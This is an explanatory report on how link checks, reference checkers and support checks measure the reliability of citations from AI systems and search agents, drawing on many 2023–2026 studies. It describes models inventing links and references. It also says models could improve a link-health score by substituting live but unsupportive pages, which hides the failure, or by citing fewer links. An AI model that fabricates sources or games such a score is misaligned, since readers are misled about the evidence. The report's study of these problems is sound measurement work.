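A program can compare a cited passage with the live page only if it receives the page. To find out how often it does, Zhang requested 10,307 web addresses between 19 and 21 October 2026. Of these, 4,795 came from ExpertQA, a collection of AI answers whose claims and sources were checked by specialists in 2023. Another 2,498 were pages on 1,507 websites, from very popular to fairly obscure, including some that publish text especially for language models. The remaining 3,014 were nonsense addresses, two on each of those websites.

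Zhang used two clients. The plain client sent one GET request, followed any redirects and saved whatever came back, much as a link checker does. The browser-based client opened the same address in Chromium without a visible window, ran the page's scripts, and saved the text and a screenshot. Zhang tested one of the two nonsense addresses on each site with the plain client only. Both clients identified themselves as an ordinary desktop Chrome browser, and neither tried to solve a CAPTCHA.

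### Seven kinds of 200

The plain client received 4,560 replies with a status of 200, including 172 for nonsense addresses. A language model sorted them into seven kinds.

| Kind | What the program received | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The article, product, document or listing | 3,575 |
| Block page | A refusal, such as "location not supported" | 83 |
| Bot challenge | A CAPTCHA or a script that tests for a real browser | 159 |
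| Empty application shell | Menus and a footer, with nothing between them | 354 |
| Error or substitute page | A "not found" message, the homepage or an unrelated page | 341 |
| Parked domain | A placeholder on a domain that nobody is using | 27 |
| Consent wall | A privacy notice in front of the text | 21 |

Among the shells, one shop's product grid said only "Loading", and some sports pages arrived without the scores.

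Even a page in the first row can be incomplete. Zhang measured how many of the sentences and numbers in the browser's version also appeared in the plain version, and counted a page as unusable if the average share was below half. Including these pages, 20.9% of the 200 OK replies for real pages were unusable. The cut-off is generous, since among pages where both clients received content, 17.3% lost more than a tenth of their sentences and numbers in the plain version, but only 2.3% fell below half. If the missing tenth of the fictional agency page were the table of hospital admissions, the page would count as usable, but a support check would fail.

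The 20.9% is probably somewhat too high. Claude, a different model from the one that assigned the labels, reviewed 300 replies from a subset of sites that Zhang had set aside for testing. Based on the automatic labels, the unusable share of real pages in that subset was 25.5%, and the review lowered it to 20.0% (95% confidence interval 13.3% to 27.7%). A similar correction to the whole collection would lower 20.9% to about 16%.

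People did only a small part of the labelling. Zhang labelled 60 of the reviewed pages without seeing Claude's answers and agreed with Claude on 47 of the 57 that could be decided. Zhang and Claude then discussed the ten disagreements and settled on Claude's answer every time. Six of these reversals had a good reason, because Zhang had judged the browser's version or the live site instead of the plain text. But since Claude took part in the discussion, the 82% agreement beforehand is the only independent comparison.

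### Asking for a page that cannot exist

A program can often recognise a CAPTCHA or an empty shell from the reply itself, but a homepage served in place of a missing article is harder to spot. Bar-Yossef, Broder and colleagues (2004), in *Sic Transit Gloria Telae*, solved much of this problem by comparing the reply with the server's response to an address that almost certainly doesn't exist. Their test has four steps:

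1. Request the address in question. If the server returns an error such as 404, the page is dead.
2. Otherwise, request an address in the same directory that ends in 25 random letters.
3. If the server returns an error for the random address, assume that it reports missing pages properly and that the original page is live.
4. If both requests succeed, compare them. The original is a soft 404 if both took the same number of redirects and ended at the same address or at almost identical text.

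The random address has to be in the same directory as the link being tested because different servers may handle different parts of a large site. In 2004, IBM's website returned a 404 for a random address at the top level but served a homepage for one in its US section. The number of redirects matters too. The German Eurosport address reached its page after two redirects, while a random address on the site took three to reach the same page.

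The test exempts a site's front page, which may legitimately redirect to the same place as a nonsense address, so it can't detect when a new owner has replaced the front page of an abandoned domain. It can also miss retired pages on a site that redirects their addresses to the homepage but returns a proper 404 for an address made of random letters, because the third step would classify those pages as live. Using this test, Bar-Yossef and colleagues classed 205 of 1,244 dead links (about 16%) as soft 404s. (Zhang attributes 29% to them, which doesn't match these counts.) Aturban and colleagues later adapted the method for their study of web annotations, treating a page as missing or behind a login if it was at least 93% identical to the response for an altered address.

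In Zhang's version, 13.1% of the sites that answered a request for a random address returned a 200. Only 42 of the 172 replies had redirected to the homepage, so a program that looked only for such redirects would have missed three quarters of them. Comparing each reply with the site's reply to a second random address worked better. Zhang could make this comparison for 170 replies, and in 133 cases the two were very similar.

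Prieto, Álvarez and Cacheda (2014) reported in *Soft-404 Pages, A Crawling Problem* that 7.35% of servers behaved this way, but the two samples are too different to show an increase. The 13.1% figure is a share of sites, not of citations, so on roughly one site in eight, a link check would probably pass an address that a model had invented.

### Live pages that turn programs away

A link check also counts some live pages as dead. In Zhang's study, 25.7% of the cited sources returned a 401 (login required), 403 (forbidden) or 429 (too many requests) to the plain client. The browser-based client received a 200 for 43.5% of all the blocked pages in the study, though some of those replies were challenges or shells.

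Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, found the same problem in newer AI answers. Between 6.6% and 17.0% of the links from three commercial models returned a 403 error, mostly links to academic publishers and research sites such as ScienceDirect, MDPI and ResearchGate. The researchers reopened 383 of these links in an automated browser and concluded that 99.7% were not dead.

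That figure is easy to misread, because only 15.9% of the links opened the actual content. Another 83.8% led to a paywall, a bot check or a similar barrier on a working site. This is good evidence against treating a 403 as a dead link, but it doesn't show that each document exists. A security service can refuse a visitor before the site's own server looks for the page, so a real article and an invented one can produce the same 403.

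Whether a site refuses a request also depends on which program appears to be making it. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, sent popular websites requests that differed only in the name the program gave for itself. Of the sites that served the program when it called itself Chrome, 21% refused it when it called itself ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI's page fetcher uses. Only 0.5% refused it when it called itself Firefox. Most of the refusals came from sites behind two intermediaries, Cloudflare and Akamai. Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026).

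The AI company's own program can often retrieve pages that refuse an imitation of it. When Chen and colleagues used Anthropic's fetcher to request 180 pages that had refused a program using the fetcher's name, it received 77% of them, presumably because sites could verify its network address. An auditor may therefore get a 403 from a page that the AI system read without difficulty. The auditor also has an awkward incentive to mislabel the program, because on the campus network used for the main tests, 61% of the refusals the plain client received under an AI name disappeared when it was labeled as Chrome.

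Small technical details of a browser can also affect whether a site blocks it. For *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) visited 10,000 popular sites with four automated browsers. Chromium without a visible window received a 403, 429 or 503 from 15% of the sites, compared with about 7% for each of the others. They then removed the word "Headless" from the information this version sent about itself and retried the sites that had sent a 403 only to it. Three quarters of the sites that replied now let it in. Of 81 web-measurement papers they surveyed, 83% did not mention blocking.

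Making an exception for 403s would not fully solve the problem. In *Web Crawl Refusals*, Ansar, Sperotto and Holz (2025) found explicit refusals under 31 status codes among the error replies in a 2023 web crawl. One was 430, which has no official meaning but is used by the shopping platform Shopify. A 429 should mean that a program could get the page by slowing down, but 40% of the sites that used it for refusals did so persistently.

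### What happened to 100 cited links

Of the 4,795 cited addresses in Zhang's study, 52.1% returned a 200 to the plain client, but 23.2% of those replies were unusable. The client could therefore read 40.0% of all the addresses.

| Outcome for the plain client | Links out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 200 with usable text | 40 |
| 200 without usable text | 12 |
| Refused with a 401, 403 or 429 | 26 |
| Dead: a 404, a 410 or no such domain | 12 |
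| Other failures, including pages the site asks programs not to fetch | 10 |

A link check would report 52 working links and 48 broken ones. But 12 of the 52 would not return usable text, and only 12 of the 48 would be clearly dead. The count of working links without usable text may be too high, because about a third of the real pages automatically labeled unusable in the reviewed sample were usable. If the same were true here, the plain client could read 44 links instead of 40.

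These proportions depend heavily on which sources an AI system cites. Among the cited sources, four hosts (Scribd, MDPI, BioMed Central and Springer) returned 67% of the block and challenge pages that had a 200 status. All the requests also came from one location during one week, and requests from another network might have been refused more or less often.

### How a failed fetch turns into drift

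Unusable pages distort checks of whether a source supports a claim, as well as counts of working links. Zhang tested 6,156 claim-source pairs from ExpertQA that specialists had judged at least partly supported. A language model judged whether the passage saved in 2023 supported each claim, and then whether the most relevant part of the live page did. A pair counted as drifted if the saved passage supported the claim but the live page did not.

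Suppose the fictional health agency now shows the program a CAPTCHA with the text "Verify you are human". That text doesn't mention hospital admissions, so the judge correctly answers that it doesn't support the claim. The program then records that the agency changed its page, even though anyone who opens the page in a browser can still read the sentence about the 30% fall.

When Zhang counted every 200 as the cited page, 274 of 1,254 pairs (21.9%) appeared to have drifted. But 217 of those 274 had replies labelled unusable. Excluding all unusable replies, including those that had not appeared to drift, left 57 drifted pairs out of 981 (5.8%). Counting every 200 therefore made more pairs seem to have a readable page, 52.6% instead of 40.5%, but also made drift among them seem almost four times as common.

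The lower rate, however, leaves out some pages that may also have failed a reader. Of the 217 replies, 73 were blocks or challenges and 48 were shells or incomplete pages, most of which a person could probably have read in a browser. The other 96 were error pages, substitutes and parked domains, where the cited content may have been gone. Adding those 96 to the 57 gives 153 failures among roughly 1,100 pairs, or about 14%. If the labels are right, that is a better estimate of how often a link that returned a 200 no longer led a reader to support for the claim.

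There is some evidence that the "unusable" labels aren't always right. Of the 1,254 pairs, 273 had replies labelled unusable, but the judge still found support for the claim in 56 of those 273. Either those pages were usable after all, or the part that arrived included the relevant passage. The judge also makes mistakes, which may account for some of the gap between the two drift rates.

Bad fetching can also change which AI system looks worst. Some ExpertQA answers drew on Google search, and others on Sphere, a fixed collection of web pages. When every 200 response was counted, one system that used Sphere had the highest apparent drift, at 33.3%. After Zhang removed the unusable replies, its rate fell to 6.2%, below the 10.3% of another Sphere system. The corrected rates don't support a firm ranking either, because each rests on only 6 to 26 drifted pairs.

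### What the cheap tests catch

Zhang tried several ways to detect an unusable page from the plain client's reply. The best combination of simple rules flagged a reply if the site had redirected the request from a specific page to the homepage, the text resembled the site's reply to a random address, or the text was shorter than 930 characters. The table shows the results for the reviewed sample, with 99 unusable and 195 usable replies. Because 31 of the unusable replies were for nonsense addresses, the middle column gives the results for real pages alone.

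| Test | Unusable replies caught | Unusable real pages caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect to the homepage | 10% | 6% | 0% |
| Comparison with a random address | 35% | 7% | 3% |
| Short text | 76% | 81% | 7% |
| The three combined | 86% | 79% | 6% |
| A language model reading the page | 57% | 50% | 6% |
| A text classifier trained on labelled pages | 91% | 87% | 13% |

For real pages, text length accounts for nearly all of the combination's detections. It caught slightly more alone than in the combination because Zhang tuned the cut-offs separately. The random-address comparison is useful mainly for addresses that never existed. The language model did surprisingly badly because it accepted two thirds of the empty shells as content. The trained classifier caught the most, but it rejected 27% of the usable pages among the cited sources.

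The combined rules missed 14 replies, nine of them shells with enough menu or licence text to pass the length test. A length rule also rejects short but complete pages, including the 51-byte text file that the HTTP standard gives as an example of a successful reply. Cloudflare adds a "cf-mitigated" header to each of its challenge pages, so a program that keeps the headers as well as the status code can identify them without reading any text.

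In the drift test, using the combined rules to discard bad replies reduced the apparent rate from 21.9% to 10.2%, still well above the 5.8% calculated from the labels. The rules are more useful for deciding which pages to open in a browser. Zhang simulated this for 920 pages that had returned a 200. Opening only the flagged fifth in the browser produced usable text for 81.4% of the pages and took an average of 5.8 seconds per page. Opening every page in the browser took an average of 20.6 seconds and produced usable text for 80.3%, because some pages worked only in the plain client. With the faster method, 7.8% of the pages were unusable but passed all three rules, so the program would have treated them as the cited source.

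## What can a link check reveal about invented sources?

Link checks are most useful for catching sources that never existed. If a check shows that an AI system invented a page's address, the page can't support the claim. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a court sanctioned a New York lawyer who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Looking up the cases would have exposed the problem without anyone having to interpret them.

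Support checks also depend on existence checks. Suppose an AI report has 100 links, of which 10 are invented and 72 of the other 90 support their claims. An evaluation that skips the pages it can't open will report support for 80% of the 90 it opened, but a reader will find support behind only 72% of all the links. Rao and colleagues criticize existing tests of deep research agents for this.

The test also takes very little work. The researchers' tool, urlhealth, is 83 lines of Python. They used a similar program to test 168,021 links in one of their two collections, far more than people could compare with claims by hand.

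### Separating invented links from stale ones

Because a 404 doesn't show whether a page ever existed, Rao and colleagues also consult the Wayback Machine. Their rule has three steps:

1. Send a HEAD request that looks like an ordinary browser's, and try GET if the server answers with a 403, 405 or 501.
2. Count the link as dead if the result is an error code in the 400s or 500s, or if no reply arrives. Leave out 403s.
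3. Look up each dead link in the Wayback Machine. A snapshot from any date makes it a stale link, and the absence of one makes it a fabricated link.

The best-known results, that 5–18% of links are dead and 3–13% are fabricated, come from DRBench, a set of 100 research tasks in Chinese and English with stored answers from 23 systems. The paper reports 53,090 links for the ten systems it analyses, but the counts for those ten add up to 23,269. The larger number apparently covers all 23 systems. In the table below, the last column is the fourth divided by the third.

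| System | Links | Dead | Dead without a snapshot | Share of dead links without a snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 38% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 81% |
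| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 100% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini search preview | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 100% |

About two thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent had once worked, which suggests the agent found them in an out-of-date search index. The last four models had no such stale links. Rao and colleagues think these models may write addresses without drawing on their search results, but could not inspect the systems to confirm it. A fresher index would help with stale links, while requiring a system to cite only pages it has visited would help with invented ones.

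The 13% rate is for one product, Google's deep research agent, which supplied almost half of the links. No other system had a rate above 8.8%. The paper concludes that deep research agents invent links more often than ordinary search models (10.7% against 4.8%), but it tested only two agents, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight search models.

The larger collection, based on ExpertQA questions, does not separate stale links from fabricated ones. About 8.2% of its links were dead. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of dead links ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. According to the appendix, the program took these links from the fields where the search tools list their results, so some may never have been cited in an answer.

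### Why the fabrication rate is not a lower bound

Rao and colleagues describe their fabrication rates as "conservative lower bounds". The rule can miss invented links. If a model makes up an address on a site that returns a 200 for any address, as 13.1% of sites did in Zhang's test, the link counts as live. If the site blocks programs with a 403, the rule leaves the link out.

But the rule can also misclassify real pages as invented. Suppose the fictional health agency publishes its page on the heart medicine and deletes it six months later, and no archive saves a copy. The address returns a 404 and has no snapshot, so the AI system that cited it appears to have made it up.

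A missing archive snapshot can only move a link from stale to fabricated, so gaps in the archive can only raise the paper's estimate of fabricated links. The paper instead calls its estimate a lower bound, arguing that these gaps can make fabricated links look stale. A footnote acknowledges that missing snapshots "over-count hallucinated ones", and an appendix more accurately calls the estimates approximate.

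The rule also counts some working links as dead. The main study treated connection errors as dead links, so it classified any such link without a snapshot as fabricated. When the team reopened 65 links with connection errors in an automated browser, 52% led to working sites.

The Internet Archive's follow-up to the Pew study gives an idea of how large the overcount could be. Nearly four in ten of the dead pages, all of which had once existed, had no copy in the Wayback Machine, so applying the rule would have wrongly counted them as invented.

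*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer comparison, using 171,264 conversations collected from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The study applied nearly the same rule, looking for snapshots only after a 404 or 410, and recorded whether each cited address had appeared in the system's search results. A model that copies an address from its search results hasn't invented it, so the rule should label almost none of those links as fabricated. For ChatGPT, it labelled 3,190 of 159,580 such links (2.00%) as fabricated. The rate was only 0.97% for links that had not appeared in the search results, where real inventions should be more common. Among the search-result links that returned a 404 or 410, 55% had no snapshot.

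In the DRBench table, the share of dead links without a snapshot is 35–38% for the two Claude models and OpenAI's deep research agent, no higher than one would expect if these systems had invented nothing. The shares for the Gemini systems and the other four OpenAI models are well above 55%, which is much stronger evidence of invention, although those four OpenAI models had only about 110 dead links between them. The comparison is rough because the collections differ in their pages, dates and error codes, but it suggests that the share of dead links without a snapshot is more informative than the fabrication rate alone.

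### What happens when a model repairs its own links

Rao and colleagues also gave urlhealth as a tool to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Each model answered 435 ExpertQA questions and could check and revise its links over several rounds. The tool is more cautious than the rule in the main study because it looks for a snapshot only after a 404 and labels every result other than a 200 or 404 as unknown.

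The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. The paper's abstract reports these as reductions of 6 to 79 times, but its table of outcomes doesn't quite match. The table lists 0.6% of GPT-5.1's links as stale and another 1.8% as probably fabricated, or 2.4% in total, and Gemini's two figures add up to 0.7%. On those numbers, the improvement was about sevenfold for GPT-5.1 and ninefold for Gemini. That would still be a large improvement from such a simple tool, though the status of 10% to 20% of the links remained unknown. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, did much worse because it called the tool but kept producing links that the tool had already flagged, in some cases for up to 14 rounds.

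Neither the paper nor its appendices measure whether the repaired links supported their claims. This is a serious gap, because a model can replace a dead link with a live one that doesn't support the claim. Suppose it has attached an invented address on the health agency's site to the sentence "The drug cut hospital admissions by 30%". After urlhealth flags the address, the model might search again and find the page that describes the trial. But it could also link to the agency's homepage, which contains nothing about the trial. Both repairs improve the score equally, but the second may leave the reader worse off than the dead link did, because it hides the failure.

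Repairing a dead link can also remove the evidence for a claim. If the agency has deleted the trial page but the Wayback Machine has a copy that states the 30%, the best repair is a link to that copy. A model that instead links to a live page about the drug's side effects leaves its claim without support.

Models can also improve the score by citing fewer links. GPT-5.1 averaged 46.4 links per question in the main study and 11.1 with the tool, although the two counts may not cover the same kinds of links. Checking whether the evidence improved would require comparing the claims with their sources before and after the repairs.

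### False alarms in reference checkers

Many AI citations are conventional references with authors, a title, a journal, a year and sometimes a permanent identifier such as a DOI. A program can search bibliographic databases to check whether such a work exists. This can take as little computing as a link check. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a tool that runs in seconds on an ordinary laptop without an internet connection.

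Existence checks have shown that invented references can be common in raw model output. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and checked 375,440 of them. Depending on the model, between 14% and 95% were invented.

Published papers contain far fewer, and this makes the checker's own mistakes more important. Xu and colleagues ran their program on 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers on machine learning and security. It flagged 2,530, and a team of 16 people spent about a month going through them. They confirmed 739 as invalid. The program had wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 genuine references, yet there were more than two unconfirmed flags for every confirmed one. (The share of papers with an invalid reference still rose, from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025.)

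The same effect appears when models differ in quality. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) examined titles that had no match in a bibliographic database, 100 from each of two models, by having another model search the web for them. Of the 100 from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the weaker model, 3 were correctly titled real works that the database search had missed, compared with 21 of the 100 from GPT-5.1. As models invent less, a growing share of "not found" results will be false alarms.

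In one case, the checker's own errors produced nearly all of the apparent phantom citations. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, withdrew an earlier finding that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models led nowhere. The first audit had extracted the citations from PDF files, where lost spaces often joined an identifier to the text after it. The program could not find the combined string, so it recorded the identifier as invented. The second audit used bibliographies from the authors' source files instead. None of the 939 supposed phantoms was a fabrication. The new program verified 652 as real works, and another 208 matched no reference at all, probably because they were scraps of tables and captions.

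The second audit found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. The first had missed all of them, partly because it had extracted no citations from 16 of the papers. İlter made the final judgements with help from Claude and no independent second reviewer, but a few mistakes would still leave the rate far below 17%. Extraction errors may also affect link checks. Rao and colleagues used a text pattern to pull the DRBench addresses out of answers that were partly in Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words. If the pattern captured text past the end of an address, the resulting link would probably return a 404 and have no snapshot. The paper describes no check for this.

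Current tools are still prone to false alarms. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five of them on 104 references from three documents. They had first checked the references by hand and found that 71 were genuine and 33 were faulty.

| Tool | Faulty references caught, out of 33 | Genuine references flagged, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
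| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Common causes of false alarms were errors in reading PDFs and gaps in the databases. HalluCiteChecker can work offline because it searches local copies of three databases, but these mostly cover computing and related research, so it would miss many genuine medical papers. It had the fewest false alarms in this small test, but at the same rates it would flag about 2,500 genuine references in İlter's collection, along with perhaps 7 of the 13 fabricated ones. Some evaluations can't measure false alarms. For example, *Hallucination Detector* (2026) tested its tool only on 100 known fakes.

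Studies also differ in what they count as fake. Xu and colleagues compared only titles. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts a reference as fake if its title, authors, identifier, venue or year is inconsistent with the record, with some allowance for preprints. By this standard, the commercial checker GPTZero caught about 72% of the fakes in the CiteAudit collection.

The share of references counted as invented can depend heavily on the definition used. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, examined 7,581 model-generated references that named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it. Only 48.3% were correct in every field, mainly because the models had invented co-authors. The rest would pass a title check but could count as invented under a stricter definition.

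A reference with a working identifier can also contain errors that a link check would miss. One model in the same study gave the exact title of a paper on fat tissue and heart disease, but with an identifier that led to a paper on orthodontics. İlter found a survey that cited the real paper "Self-Refine" with its correct identifier, but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title.

### How often do newer models invent sources?

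How often a model invents references depends heavily on whether it has sources to copy from. Topaz and colleagues asked 26 models, without web search, to supply the one reference missing from each of a set of biomedical passages. Depending on the model, between 10.2% and 98.4% of responses contained a fabricated reference. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, but it declined about half of the requests, and 21.3% of the references it did supply were fabricated. For the five models first released in 2026, the overall rate was 35.3%. By contrast, *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) had models choose references from a supplied list of papers, and no model's average rate of citing works outside the list exceeded 1.2%.

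Web search appears to have a similar effect. Amani and colleagues gave several 2026 models the same 1,000 prompts and let them search. Their rule labelled 1 of GPT-5.3's 534 cited links as fabricated, 6 of Grok 4.3's 4,406, and 121 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 6,790. Every link Claude cited came from its search results, so the model had not made up those 121 addresses.

The best models of late 2026 rarely invent certain kinds of sources, even from memory. In *NitiBench+*, models cited sections of Thai law without a search tool, and researchers checked those sections against a collection of statutes, leaving out citations that the collection couldn't confirm or rule out. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. The worst open-weight model invented 53%. Statutes are a fairly easy case, since a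 guessed section number in a long law will often exist.

Citing the relevant section was much harder. The researchers compared the models' citations with the court's, using a score called F1. It runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's sections that the court also cited with the share of the court's sections that the model found. Working from memory, the proprietary models scored between 0.12 and 0.60. Some of the sections that the models cited and the court didn't may also have been relevant, so the score may overstate the errors. Checking only whether the cited sections exist would have found almost nothing wrong with the best models' citations.

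## When the link works, how often does the source support the claim?

Most links from AI systems that search the web do open. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested how often the linked pages support the claims of 14 language models. The models worked as deep research agents and wrote reports in answer to 130 questions from two public test sets.

A program split the reports into sentences, matched the sentences to their links and fetched the cited pages. Every claim-source pair then received a 0 or a 1 on each of three tests:

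1. **Link Works.** Could the program retrieve content from the address? A 403, a 404 or a timeout counted as a failure.
2. **Relevant Content.** Did a judge model consider the page to be on the same topic as the claim?
3. **Fact Check.** Did a judge model find that the page supported the facts, numbers and dates in the claim?

Despite its name, Fact Check is a support check, not a test of truth.

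| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Claim supported | Most that a link check could catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% | 6% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% | 2% |
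| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% | 10% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% | 29% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% | 21% |

The last column, which is not in the paper, divides the share of failed links by the share of unsupported claims. It assumes that no pair with a failed link counted as supported. For Claude Opus 4.5, that is 1.3 divided by 23.2, or about 6%.

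One of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links failed. If Fact Check tested the same citations, about 1,130 of them lacked support, and a link check would have found at most one of those. The topic test would have found at most 12% of them. At least 46 of every 100 GPT-5.4 citations therefore led to a working page on the right subject that, according to the judge model, did not support the sentence.

Link checks caught the most problems for Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B, two open models that had trouble with the task. They produced a report with valid citations for only 30% and 40% of the questions, compared with at least 83% for the proprietary models. Newer models were not consistently better at citing sources that supported their claims. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2, although Sonnet 4.6 improved on Sonnet 4.5.

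### Why the same check caught 73% of the Supreme Court's failures

A link check found 73% of the failed citations in Supreme Court opinions and about 70% of those in the New York Times. The table below shows that AI citations are much worse, but that this is only part of the explanation. For the AI models, the third column gives the share of working links whose page did not support the claim.

| Citations | Failed the link check | Working links that failed a closer check | Share of failures a link check caught |
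|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court opinions | 36% | 22% | 73% |
| New York Times articles | 25% | 13% | about 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 48% | at most 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 22% | at most 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 52% | 0% |

Working links failed to support the claim about as often in Claude Opus 4.5's reports as in the Court's opinions, but more of the Court's links were dead. The Court's oldest links were 17 years old when the Harvard team tested them, and dead links made up most of the failures. The AI agents had found their pages shortly before citing them, so hardly any had had time to disappear.

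The two groups of citations also went wrong at different times. People chose and checked the legal sources, which later decayed, mostly in ways that produce an error code. An AI citation can already be wrong when the agent writes it, and checking the link's status code won't detect that error.

The closer checks also measured different things. The Harvard assistants looked for the material that the Court had cited but didn't check whether it supported the Court's statement, so a citation to a page that was still online would have passed even if a justice had misread it. The Court's 22% therefore counts only decay, while almost all of Claude Opus 4.5's 22% must be mismatches between claim and page.

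A link check will look more useful if the auditor waits. Suppose a quarter of Claude Opus 4.5's links die over the next few years, regardless of whether they supported their claims. A link check would then catch about 60% of all the failures, up from 6%. But it would still miss every citation whose page survived but never supported the claim, and more than three quarters of the dead links it flagged would have led to pages that did support their claims.

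### Could the design of the study explain the failures?

Several choices that Onweller and colleagues made could cause a sound citation to fail.

The researchers cut each page to its first 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words, before the topic test. They don't mention this limit for Fact Check. If it applied there too, a claim would fail whenever its evidence came after the cutoff. On the fictional health agency's page, a long introduction about heart disease could push the table of hospital admissions past the limit. The judge would then see a page on the right topic without the 30% figure, a pattern the study often found.

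The program also counted a link at the end of a passage as a citation for all the preceding sentences that had no link. Suppose an AI report says that heart failure is a common reason for hospital admission, that the new drug is taken once a day, and that it cut admissions by 30%, with the agency link after the last sentence. If the page covers only the trial result, two of the three claims fail. A reader might agree, or might assume that the link was meant only for the 30% figure. Under this rule, a model that puts one link at the end of each paragraph will tend to score worse than one that cites every sentence.

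A claim scored 0 on Fact Check if the page contradicted it or didn't mention it, or if the judge was uncertain. GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, but the other 52.3% of its claims were not necessarily false. The paper doesn't separate contradictions from missing evidence, although a reader would probably consider a contradiction much more serious.

Another problem is that the judge considered each source separately, even when a sentence had several links. For the sentence "The drug cut hospital admissions by 30% and costs £400 a year", an agent might link to both the agency page and a price list. Each page supports half of the sentence, so both pairs fail, even though the pages together support all of it. This may have happened often. GPT-5.4 had 2,159 link evaluations, but the paper reports no more than 1,272 cited passages for any model, so many of GPT-5.4's passages probably had more than one link.

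All four choices tend to lower the support rates. CAPTCHA pages that passed the link test would also lower them, but those pages would fail the topic test, so they can account for at most about 6 of GPT-5.4's 52 unsupported citations per 100. Pages that loaded with a headline but without their tables could account for more.

The sample was also probably smaller than it seems. All 14 published success rates are multiples of 1/30, and several, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, are impossible with 130 questions. Each model most likely answered 30 questions. If so, Pixtral Large's results come from only five reports. The paper gives no margins of error. Onweller and colleagues say they calibrated the Fact Check judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions, but they don't report how often they agreed with it.

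The exact support rates are therefore uncertain, and small differences between models mean little. The finding about link checks is much more robust. In Claude Opus 4.5's case, 1.3% of links were dead. For a link check to catch 73% of its failures, its total failure rate could be only 1.8%. The study measured 23.2%, so more than nine in ten of the measured failures would have to be measurement errors.

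### Medical answers and early search engines

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a more forgiving test in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. According to Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, their program splits each answer to a medical question into statements and checks each statement against the sources the answer provides. A statement can pass even if its evidence is at a neighbouring link.

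Even under this rule, about 30% of the statements by GPT-4o with web search had no support, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported. Across the seven models in the study, about 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported. These figures are higher than those for individual statements because a single unsupported statement is enough for an answer to fail.

The two GPT-4o figures also suggest that the unsupported statements were concentrated in certain answers. If they had been spread at random, an answer with five statements would have been fully supported only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The actual share of fully supported answers was just over half. An auditor who samples one claim from each report could get a reasonable estimate of the overall support rate but would learn little about which reports to trust.

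The GPT-4o result is close to what Onweller and colleagues found for Claude Haiku 4.5 and higher than most of their other results. The more forgiving test probably explains part of the gap, but the questions also differed. A common medical question often has an answer on many health websites, while a deep research task may require an agent to combine obscure sources. Doctors independently assessed some of the medical answers, and their judgements supported the results.

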